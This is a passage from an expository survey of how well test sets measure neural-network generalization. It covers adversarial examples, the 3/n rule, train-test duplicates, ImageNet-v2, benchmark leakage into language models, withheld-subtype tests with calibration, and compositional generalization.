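where $U$ is the highest probability density of the class. This is informative only if $U$ is moderate, which means that the class is spread over much of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volumes of image classes and found them extremely small. For photographs of vegetable seeds with 96 by 96 pixels, the average estimate implies that $U$ is at least about $e^{80{,}000}$. The theorem then guarantees a nearby error only for $\varepsilon$ above about 160, and the distance from an entirely black image to an entirely white one is 166. The estimates rely on large numbers of artificially altered copies of each photograph, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the theorem to become useful.

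In their experiments, networks nevertheless became easier to fool at higher resolution. One classifier of the seed photographs could be fooled on 90 percent of the images with a mean squared change per pixel value that was a tenth as large at 400 by 400 pixels as at 64 by 64. However, these searches could change any pixel, and such changes usually produce images outside the domain.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a different explanation for this vulnerability. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90 percent confident that it belonged to a given class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in about 10 to 20. If the region a network assigns to each class extends in almost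 every dimension, any image is close to the region of some other class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted noise better. But most of the images in these regions look like noise to people, so the explanation concerns inputs outside the domain and does not account for errors on the spheres or rendered objects.

A search for errors inside the domain of photographs would have to stay among realistic photographs, but no exact test exists for whether an image is realistic. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) describes two approximations. One uses a learned generator, and the other restricts changes to the directions in which the training images vary most. Either can produce unrealistic images, and some of Stutz and colleagues' altered faces visibly were.

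Madan and colleagues applied CMA-Search to ImageNet photographs, using a model that estimates how a scene would look from a slightly different position. They found small changes of viewpoint that led ResNet18 and CLIP, a large network trained on images and captions, to misclassify the picture. They discarded blurry generated images, but subtler flaws could still have caused some of the errors, and they call these examples only approximately in-distribution. A real photograph taken from the new position would show whether the change of viewpoint alone caused a given error.

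## What a held-out test set shows and hides

A random held-out test set contains some inputs that were missing from training. In the Zipf example with 50,000 training draws, they make up about 17 percent of the test set. The test set can therefore give a good estimate of the average error on new inputs and still contain too few inputs of any rare kind to show how the network handles that kind.

### The 3/n rule

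For $n$ independent test draws and a true error of $R$, the test error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{R(1-R)/n}$. With a true error of 2 percent and 10,000 draws, this is 0.14 percentage points, so the test error will usually be within 0.3 points of the true error. The Hoeffding margin of 1.2 points is wider because it holds for every error rate.

The formula is no help when a network makes no errors on the test set, because setting $R=0$ would suggest perfect certainty. A direct calculation works better. The probability of $n$ correct answers in a row is $(1-R)^n$, and a tester can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every value of $R$ that makes this probability less than 0.05. The remaining values satisfy

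$$(1-R)^n\ge 0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad R\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Suppose a classifier fails on one input in a million. If a fleet of cars sends it ten million pictures a day, it makes about ten errors a day, but most test sets would not reveal any.

| Test draws | Upper limit on the error rate after zero errors | Chance that a one-in-a-million failure appears at least once |
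|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% |

Showing that the error rate is no higher than one in a million takes three million correct answers in a row, or about 4.7 million answers if one is wrong. The labels must be just as reliable. If labellers get one picture in 10,000 wrong, three million pictures will include about 300 wrong labels, and someone has to check every picture where the network and the label disagree. Methods that predict such rare failures from smaller tests need further assumptions.

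The rule applies to each kind of input separately. If snowy night pictures make up half a percent of the distribution, a test set of 10,000 contains about 50 of them. A network that gets all 50 right could still be wrong on up to 6 percent of such pictures. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take 3,000 snowy night pictures, or about 600,000 random draws.

### Duplicates between training and test images

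A test set may also contain fewer inputs that were missing from training than its size suggests. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, drawn from a collection of about 80 million small pictures from the web. The web contains many copies of the same photograph, some shifted, stretched or recoloured, and one copy can end up in the training set and another in the test set.

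Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for such copies. They trained a network on each training set and used its internal features to find the most similar training image for every test image. One person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, and counted two images as duplicates if they came from the same camera shot or were so alike that the difference showed only at a second glance.

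| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates between test and training set | 286 | 891 |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Error of ResNet-110 on the full test set | 5.3% | 26.1% |
| Its error on test images with a training duplicate | 0% | 2.9% |
| Its error after the duplicates were replaced | 5.8% | 29.2% |

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the same web collection and retested six architectures. The average error rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The ranking stayed the same on CIFAR-100, and two networks swapped places on CIFAR-10.

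Part of this increase occurred because the replacement images were harder than the other test images. If Barz and Denzler had only deleted the 891 CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-110's error would have risen to about 28.3 percent instead of 29.2 percent. The same arithmetic gives an error of roughly 38 percent on the replacements. They were probably harder because Barz and Denzler accepted a replacement only if it did not closely resemble any existing image, which favours unusual pictures.

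A test image that also appears in the training set raises a network's score only if the network would otherwise have got it wrong, so duplicates matter less for accurate networks. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which introduced the BiT networks, reports that removing near-duplicates from its test sets barely changed the results.

### Repeated questions

Near-duplicates can be much more common in text. In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) checked by hand 1,000 test questions from each of three collections of factual questions with short answers. The collections contained no exact duplicates, and their creators had split them at random. Even so, between 28 and 34 percent of the test questions checked had a paraphrase with the same answer in the training set. Most of these pairs differed by only one or two words.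 Between 58 and 72 percent of test questions had an answer that also occurred in the training set.

They then divided the scores by type of overlap. These are the percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions, a collection of queries to a search engine:

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Only the answer repeated | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (looks up documents) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
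| T5-11B (no documents) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (no documents) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART scored 26.5 percent overall, slightly worse than a system that can only copy training answers. The overall score does not show that BART almost never produced a correct answer that was not among the training answers.

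The overall score can still be accurate, because people often type the same questions into search engines. If a third of future questions will be repeats, a test set with the same share of repeats correctly estimates what share of future questions the system will answer, but not how well it handles new ones. The CIFAR duplicates are different, because they come from the way the images were collected, and Barz and Denzler expect them to be rare in real applications. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the effect of overlap. Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries and numbers, seldom appear in the group without overlap, so those questions may be harder for other reasons.

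### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Even a test set without duplicates can become less informative, because developers reuse it for years and keep the designs that score well on it. To test whether this had inflated scores, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The new CIFAR-10 set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 images from the same web collection as the original. ImageNet-v2 has 10,000 images from Flickr, a photo site also used for ImageNet, and they date from a similar period.

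| Data and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

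Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's errors on the old test set $T$ and the new one $T'$ into three parts:

$$\hat R_{T'}-\hat R_{T}=\underbrace{(R_{\mathcal D}-\hat R_{T})}_{\text{adaptation}}+\underbrace{(R_{\mathcal D'}-R_{\mathcal D})}_{\text{changed distribution}}+\underbrace{(\hat R_{T'}-R_{\mathcal D'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

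Here $\hat R$ is the error on a test set, and $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal D'$ are the distributions that the old and new collection procedures draw from. Sampling error is too small to explain the drop, since for 10,000 images it stays within two points with 99.99 percent confidence.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new test sets. If adaptation to the old test sets had caused the drop, these models should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.7 additional points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a changed distribution, although they could not exclude a form of adaptation that lowers every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

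The three versions of ImageNet-v2 show how sensitive accuracy is to small choices in collecting test images. All three consist of correctly labelled Flickr images. At least ten paid online workers judged whether each candidate image showed a given class, and the share who said it did is the image's selection frequency. The main version matched the selection frequencies of the original test set, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. In the second version, every image had a selection frequency of at least 70 percent, and accuracy was 3.2 points lower. The third contained the most frequently selected images of each class, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

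### Noise in the matching step

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the ImageNet drop to how selection frequencies were matched. They use coins to explain the problem. Suppose someone tries to match a pile of rigged coins, which always land heads, by flipping each coin in a fair pile ten times and keeping those that land heads every time. The recorded flips of the two groups are identical, but the kept coins are still fair.

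ImageNet's images had already passed a selection for clarity, while the new candidates came straight from Flickr and included many unclear pictures. With only about ten workers per image, some unclear pictures got a high selection frequency by luck and entered the new test set as matches for images that really were clear. In a simplified model with $n$ workers per image, the share of the new test set that is no clearer than the unfiltered candidates is

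$$\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the candidates' true selection frequencies are spread. For $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, the share is 29 percent.

To test this explanation, Engstrom and colleagues showed images from both test sets, each to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for ImageNet and 80.7 percent for ImageNet-v2, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71 and 73 percent. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise was causing the drop.

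They then estimated what the drop would have been if the images in both test sets had been equally clear. Reweighting ImageNet-v2 by the new selection frequencies reduced the drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. This estimate is still somewhat biased, because selection frequencies measured with 40 workers are noisy. A standard statistical correction for that bias reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and explicitly modeling the noise reduced it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

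Evidence from Engstrom and colleagues suggests that most of the ImageNet drop occurred because the new pictures were less recognizable, not because they were new. This fits Recht and colleagues' finding that accuracy depends heavily on selection frequency. After the correction, each additional point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, which somewhat weakens the case against adaptation. Newer models no longer clearly lose less accuracy than older ones, but there is no sign that they lose more. The remaining 3.6 points of the drop could come from adaptation, other differences between the collections, or noise that the correction missed, such as some workers selecting images more readily than others.

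The correction covers only ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, duplicates can explain little of ResNet-110's 8.3-point drop, since replacing them lowered its accuracy by only half a point in Barz and Denzler's test. The stable rankings also concern only average accuracy. Because of underspecification, two networks with equal scores can still fail on different kinds of input.

### Rewritten arithmetic problems

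Large language models learn from text that includes much of the public web, so their training data may contain published test sets. One widely used set is GSM8K, about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. To measure how much familiarity with GSM8K had raised scores, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

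The researchers took more care than usual to match the new problems to the difficulty of GSM8K. The problem writers aimed for the same distribution of solution steps, a second person solved each problem independently, and the researchers discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that could not have trained on GSM8K, because they predate its publication, also did about equally well on both sets.

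Some 2024 models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and the drop was consistent across the Phi and Mistral families. The strongest models showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not merely memorized answers.

Leaked problems explained only part of the drops. Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of the old problems, as they would if they had trained on it. However, the Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data and showed hardly any drop, while another model had one of the largest drops but gave the old text a fairly low probability. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained such models on similar problems, or picked the version that scored best on the benchmark.

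In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the variants than on the originals, and changing numbers hurt more than changing names. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, had a negligible drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added an irrelevant remark to each problem, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis, and accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points. They took these results as a sign that the language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated solution steps from their training data.

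A later retest weakened the evidence from the changed names and numbers. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and after accounting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. One model, phi-2, no longer did worse on the variants when it could write a program to do the arithmetic. Only two models remained for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than the repetition of learned patterns.

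With only 100 original problems, a model could have lost a few points without the drop being statistically significant. Długosz and colleagues also did not repeat the test that added irrelevant remarks. All their models came from the original study and had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Trouble with larger numbers is a weakness on new problems, but it reflects poor arithmetic and does not show that a model had memorized the test.

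### Leaked test items in 2025 and 2026

The evidence of leaks is much more direct for recent models. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model must fix a real bug in public software and then pass tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the official fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. OpenAI also had engineers examine 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59 percent of these, which is about 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark. One such flaw was a test that required a function name the description never mentioned. A model can hardly pass these flawed tasks without having seen the solution. A model's score can therefore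 be too low because flawed tests reject correct solutions, or too high because the model has seen leaked ones.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and its official answer. By this standard, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base leaked 80.1 percent of the GSM8K test problems and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 0.8 percent.

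When the researchers marked every leaked problem as wrong, ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.2 to 17.2 percent. Leaked problems made up 80.1 percent of the test, so the highest possible score was 19.9 percent, and the model solved about 86 percent of the problems it had not recited. It may have seen those in training too, so neither 17 nor 86 percent measures how well it solves new problems, which would require testing it on newly written ones.

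*CoEval* (2026) separated the effect of memorization from that of easier questions by deliberately training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 200 public science questions until it answered all of them correctly. The model then scored 74 percent on 100 new questions of the same kind. Before this training, it had scored 62.5 percent on the public questions and 53 percent on the new ones, so the public questions were already about 10 points easier. Memorization therefore accounted for about 16 points of the 26-point difference after training. The same training also raised the score on new questions by 21 points, which shows that a model can learn something useful from leaked test questions even when its score on them is misleading.

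A model can benefit from familiarity even when the test questions are new. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes leaked test items from two less obvious cases. In the first, the model has trained on the source material behind a question. When GPT-5.2 worked on a SWE-bench task, for example, it recalled from the software's release notes a parameter that the hidden tests required. In the second, the model has trained on so many questions with the same structure that it can answer without the intended reasoning. A search for copies of the test questions would miss both cases. Whether familiarity with a structure is a fault depends on what the test is for, since it is ordinary generalization if future inputs will have the same structure.

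Small changes to programming tasks still lower strong models' scores by many points. GPT-5.5 led on DeepSWE, a newer set of such tasks, with 70 percent when VentureBeat reported the results in May 2026. A later benchmark, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and adjusts the tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8 percent on the original tasks to 62.5 percent on the changed ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. These drops are larger than any on GSM1k, although both models still solved most of the changed tasks.

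The drops could come from leaked solutions, from training aimed at the benchmark, or from changed tasks that are harder, as with the less recognizable pictures in ImageNet-v2. Kimi-K3.1-Pro shows separate evidence of leaks. On 9 of 63 tasks in another programming benchmark, it stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so on 1. But this doesn't show how much of the 16-point drop on MaxxBench comes from leaks. Testing a model from before DeepSWE's publication, such as GPT-5.5, could help settle this, as the two older models did for GSM1k. If it lost as many points on the changed tasks, those tasks would probably just be harder.

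## Tests that withhold subtypes and combinations from training

A random test set contains few inputs of any rare kind and none of the excluded kinds. Researchers can study such inputs by removing some kinds from the training sample while keeping the set of labels fixed. After training, they compare the network's accuracy on new inputs of the kinds it has seen with its accuracy on the withheld kinds. For example, a network might learn the label "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to classify Dalmatians. Withheld kinds can make up half the test images, so chance affects this comparison much less than one based on the few rare inputs in a random test set.

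### From an appendix to BREEDS

The test goes back to an appendix in which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the term *subtype robustness*. They chose 25 broad types, such as "bird" and "vehicle", from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection that includes the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes. They counted a subtype as seen if it was one of the standard classes and unseen otherwise. They then retrained only the last layer of networks already trained on the standard classes, so that the networks classified images by broad type, and tested them on both groups. All the networks were noticeably worse on unseen subtypes, and no architecture stood out from the general trend.

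An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), also includes a test on CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups of five. When one to four classes from each group were withheld from training, the average error in naming the group was 59.7 percent on the withheld classes and 13.2 percent on the classes included in training.

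The unseen subtypes in the ImageNet test are those that the standard list leaves out. If they are more unusual than the listed ones, that partly explains the gap. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) avoids this problem by grouping the standard classes into broader classes and randomly splitting each group into a training half and a withheld half. Both halves come from the same collection, so differences in how people gathered the pictures can explain little of the gap.

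For the groups, they started from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. It was a poor guide to appearance, since it places umbrellas and roofs together as "coverings" and divides dogs far more finely than cats. Santurkar and colleagues therefore rearranged it by hand and built four tasks. In the task Living-17, for instance, networks learn "dog" from bloodhounds and Pekinese, and the withheld breeds are the Great Pyrenees and the papillon. These are the results for ResNet-50:

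| Task (the number is the count of broad classes) | Subtypes per class, seen / withheld | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, withheld | Withheld, after retraining the last layer on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10 / 10 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 4 / 4 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 2 / 2 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 2 / 2 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Retraining the last layer on images of the withheld subtypes recovered between 58 and 81 percent of the lost accuracy. The network's internal features therefore already contained most of the information needed to classify those subtypes, but the last layer had learned to use the features in a way that suited only the seen subtypes. Networks trained entirely on the withheld subtypes still did better, so the features also caused part of the loss.

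Santurkar and colleagues checked that the tasks were solvable by showing people example pictures from two unnamed classes and asking them to sort new pictures into the two groups. People lost little accuracy on withheld subtypes. On the same two-way task, the best network was more accurate than people on seen subtypes but less accurate on withheld ones. Several training methods meant to make networks more robust, such as training on adversarial noise, raised the share of their accuracy that networks kept on withheld subtypes by a few percentage points at most. Adding random noise to the training images lowered that share, in one case from 57 to 48 percent.

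### Confidence on unseen subtypes

A drop in accuracy does less harm if the network's confidence drops with it, because a person or another system can then check the doubtful cases. Su and colleagues tested whether confidence does drop, using the 25 broad ImageNet types, two of the BREEDS tasks, CIFAR-100 and iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and fungi. The ImageNet test had 383 subtypes in training and 3,872 withheld. The iNaturalist test used 25 biological orders as labels, with 3,427 species in training and another 3,427 withheld. The researchers trained up to five architectures on each dataset, from random initial weights and with only the broad labels. They did not use the withheld subtypes to choose models or adjust their settings.

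A network's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer. Su and colleagues sorted the answers into 15 bins by confidence and computed the *expected calibration error*,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{15}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and average confidence. If a network is about 90 percent confident in each of 100 answers and gets 60 of them right, that bin is off by 30 percentage points. Su and colleagues then measured three gaps between seen subtypes $S$ and unseen subtypes $U$:

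$$\Delta_{\mathrm{acc}}=\mathrm{acc}_S-\mathrm{acc}_U,\qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{conf}}=\mathrm{conf}_S-\mathrm{conf}_U,\qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{cal}}=\mathrm{ECE}_U-\mathrm{ECE}_S.$$

The table gives the results for ResNet-50, except that the CIFAR-100 row is for ResNet-18.

| Data | Accuracy, seen / unseen | Mean confidence, seen / unseen | ECE, seen / unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 types | 91.0 / 60.7 | 93.4 / 82.3 | 2.5 / 21.7 |
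| Living-17 | 89.2 / 56.8 | 93.4 / 84.4 | 4.5 / 27.6 |
| Non-living-26 | 84.0 / 45.3 | 88.1 / 71.8 | 4.4 / 26.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7 / 44.8 | 90.9 / 78.5 | 6.2 / 33.8 |
| iNaturalist | 76.2 / 63.6 | 86.6 / 82.9 | 10.3 / 19.3 |

On the 25 ImageNet types, accuracy falls by 30 points and mean confidence by only 11. On iNaturalist both fall much less, but confidence again falls by about a third as much as accuracy. The other architectures follow the same pattern. Confidence also becomes less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93 percent of the time on seen ImageNet subtypes, but only 78 percent of the time on unseen ones.

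Networks usually become less confident when an image is visibly damaged. Su and colleagues applied the 15 corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark to pictures of seen subtypes and estimated the severity at which each corruption reduced accuracy as much as unseen subtypes did. Averaged over four datasets, corruption at these severities lowered ResNet-50's mean confidence by 17.3 points, while unseen subtypes lowered it by 9.9. The comparison is weakest for iNaturalist, where most corruptions reduced accuracy more than unseen subtypes did even at the lowest severity, so only three could be matched.

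A common repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It divides the network's raw scores $z_j$ by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

Setting $T$ above 1 lowers confidence without changing the answer. With two classes and scores of 3 and 0, confidence is 95 percent at $T=1$, 92 percent at $T=1.2$ and 77 percent at $T=2.5$. Su and colleagues chose $T$ on extra images of seen subtypes, as a developer would have to. For the 25 ImageNet types this gave $T=1.2$, and the calibration error on unseen subtypes fell only from 21.7 to 17.8 points. On iNaturalist it fell from 19.3 to 8.3. Values of 2 to 3, chosen using the unseen subtypes, cut the error on those subtypes to between 2 and 5 points but made the network underconfident on seen ones. A developer would need to know which inputs belong to unseen subtypes to apply the higher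 value only to them.

Standard detection scores identify such inputs poorly. One score treats low confidence as a sign of novelty. On the 25 ImageNet types, it ranked a random unseen-subtype image as more novel than a random seen-subtype image 72 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. On iNaturalist the figure was 56 percent. With a threshold that flags 5 percent of seen-subtype images, the score flagged only 12 to 16 percent of unseen-subtype images on the ImageNet-based tests. Another score, which measures how far an image's internal features are from the typical features of each class, did slightly worse than guessing. Su and colleagues attribute the poor detection to training only on broad labels, which they say makes a network map all subtypes of a class, including new ones, to similar features.

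Their pretraining control supports this explanation but also limits how far the results generalize. They repeated the ImageNet test with a network that had first learned to distinguish the 1,000 standard classes, none of which is an unseen subtype. The accuracy gap was similar (28.0 points with pretraining and 30.3 without), but confidence fell by 14.5 points rather than 11.2, and the feature-based score was right 75 percent of the time rather than 45. Pretraining also almost eliminated the difference between unseen subtypes and corrupted images. For each point of accuracy lost, the pretrained network lost 0.52 points of confidence on unseen subtypes and 0.56 on corrupted images, compared with 0.37 and 0.76 without pretraining. The finding that networks respond less to new subtypes than to damaged images may therefore apply mainly to networks trained from scratch on broad labels, although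 the pretrained network was still overconfident.

### How the taxonomy sets the gap

The average gap on the 25 ImageNet types hides very large differences between types. These are some of the results for ResNet-50:

| Broad type | Seen subtypes | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Bird | 34 | 97.7% | 91.3% |
| Primate | 12 | 94.7% | 62.0% |
| Bear | 2 | 88.3% | 19.3% |
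| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% |

An unseen dog breed is likely to resemble one of the 117 breeds in the training set. Types with many subtypes have more training images, so Su and colleagues ran another test with a fixed number of images per type. When they spread these images over four subtypes instead of one, accuracy on unseen subtypes rose from 26 to 46 percent, and the calibration gap shrank from 31 to 23 points. The variety of the training images therefore matters independently of their number. Variety also helps to explain the milder results on iNaturalist, where networks train on an average of 137 species per order.

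The number of subtypes in a type depends partly on how finely people have chosen to divide it. Where people draw the boundaries between types also affects which answers count as correct. Hendrycks and Dietterich list "cat" and "big cat" as separate types, so a network that labels an unfamiliar big cat "cat" is marked just as wrong as one that labels it "vehicle". Merging the two types would make "cat" a correct answer.

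The BREEDS tasks contain similar cases. In Non-living-26, the training examples for "car" are racing cars and the Ford Model T, and those for "truck" are fire engines and pickups. The withheld subtypes of "car" are ambulances and police vans. Classifying an ambulance as a truck is reasonable given these training examples, but it counts as an error. The test with people does not rule out this problem, because it used random pairs of classes and would seldom have paired cars with trucks.

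Santurkar and colleagues also varied the split while keeping the classes the same. Networks lost much less accuracy when the withheld subtypes were close to the seen ones in the hierarchy than when they were far from them, although accuracy on seen subtypes was about the same. A gap of 30 points therefore depends on the taxonomy and the split as well as the network. Such figures can be used to compare networks on the same test, but they do not measure how well a network handles new subtypes in general.

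### Familiar objects from new viewpoints

A test can also withhold combinations whose parts all appear in the training sample. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, arranged images in a square grid with a row for each object category and a column for each viewpoint. They withheld one cell from every row and column, so each category and viewpoint still occurred in training. A network might see one car model only from the front and another only from the side, then have to recognize the first model from the side.

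One of the datasets, Biased-Cars, has realistic computer-generated street scenes with five car models and five ranges of viewing angle. Another has photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, in six categories and from six directions. The researchers trained networks from scratch to identify both category and viewpoint. They varied the number of category-viewpoint combinations in the training set but kept the total number of images constant, so more combinations meant fewer images of each.

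Training on more combinations substantially raised accuracy on the withheld ones but somewhat lowered accuracy on new images of the seen ones. One possible reason for the gain is that a larger set of combinations includes viewpoints closer to the withheld ones. To check this, Madan and colleagues started with the combinations closest to the withheld ones and then added increasingly distant ones. Accuracy on the withheld combinations still rose.

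The architecture also mattered. Two separate networks, one for the category and one for the viewpoint, did much better on withheld combinations than a single network that shared its layers between the two tasks. The difference was not due to size, since separate networks with an eighth as many units still beat a widened shared network on withheld combinations. On new images of seen combinations, the shared network did equally well or slightly better, so a developer who tested only on those would have slightly preferred it.

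Madan and colleagues propose that generalization depends on units that respond to one category from every viewpoint, or to one viewpoint for every category. They scaled each unit's average responses to lie between 0 and 1 and computed

$$\Gamma=\sqrt{S\cdot I},\qquad S=\frac{\hat a-\bar a}{\hat a+\bar a},\qquad I=1-(a_{\max}-a_{\min}).$$

For a unit that responds to categories, $\hat a$ is its average response to its preferred category, $\bar a$ is its average response to the others, and $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its strongest and weakest responses to the preferred category across viewpoints. A unit with $\hat a=0.9$ and $\bar a=0.1$, whose response to its preferred category varies from 0.8 to 1, scores 0.8. The typical score rose as the training sample included more combinations, and it was higher in separate networks. This fits the proposal but does not establish it, because the researchers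 observed the scores without changing them directly.

The network's design can also provide the required invariance. The final pooling layer of a ResNet-18 combines features from all positions. In a test with handwritten digits placed in nine positions, a ResNet-18 without this layer did no better than a baseline at identifying digits in withheld positions.

### New sentences from familiar words

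In research on language, the ability to handle new arrangements of known parts is called *compositional generalization*. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, define the tests with three conditions. If $\mathcal{P}$ stands for the basic parts, $\mathcal{R}$ for the rules that combine them and $\mathcal{C}$ for the resulting combinations, then

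$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{train}}\cap\mathcal{C}_{\text{test}}=\emptyset,\qquad \mathcal{P}_{\text{test}}\subseteq\mathcal{P}_{\text{train}},\qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{test}}\subseteq\mathcal{R}_{\text{train}}.$$

In the language versions of these tests, every test example combines parts and rules from training in a new way. In the benchmark SCAN, a model translates commands into actions, so that "jump twice and turn left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN. In COGS, it translates English sentences into logical formulas. The word "hedgehog", for example, appears only as a subject in training and as an object in the test.

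The original 2020 COGS study found that transformers, the type of network behind large language models, scored 96 to 99 percent on sentences like those in training but only 16 to 35 percent on new combinations, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026). Fu and Liu tested two pretrained language models from 2024 with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to reproduce the correct outputs, then trained them further with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several complete answers and receives a reward only for entirely correct ones.

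| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | With reinforcement learning | Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ (questions turned into database queries) | 81.1% | 83.1% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.0% | 71.5% | 78.1% | 79.1% |
| SCAN, longer sequences than in training | 11.9% | 18.5% | 18.4% | 22.7% |

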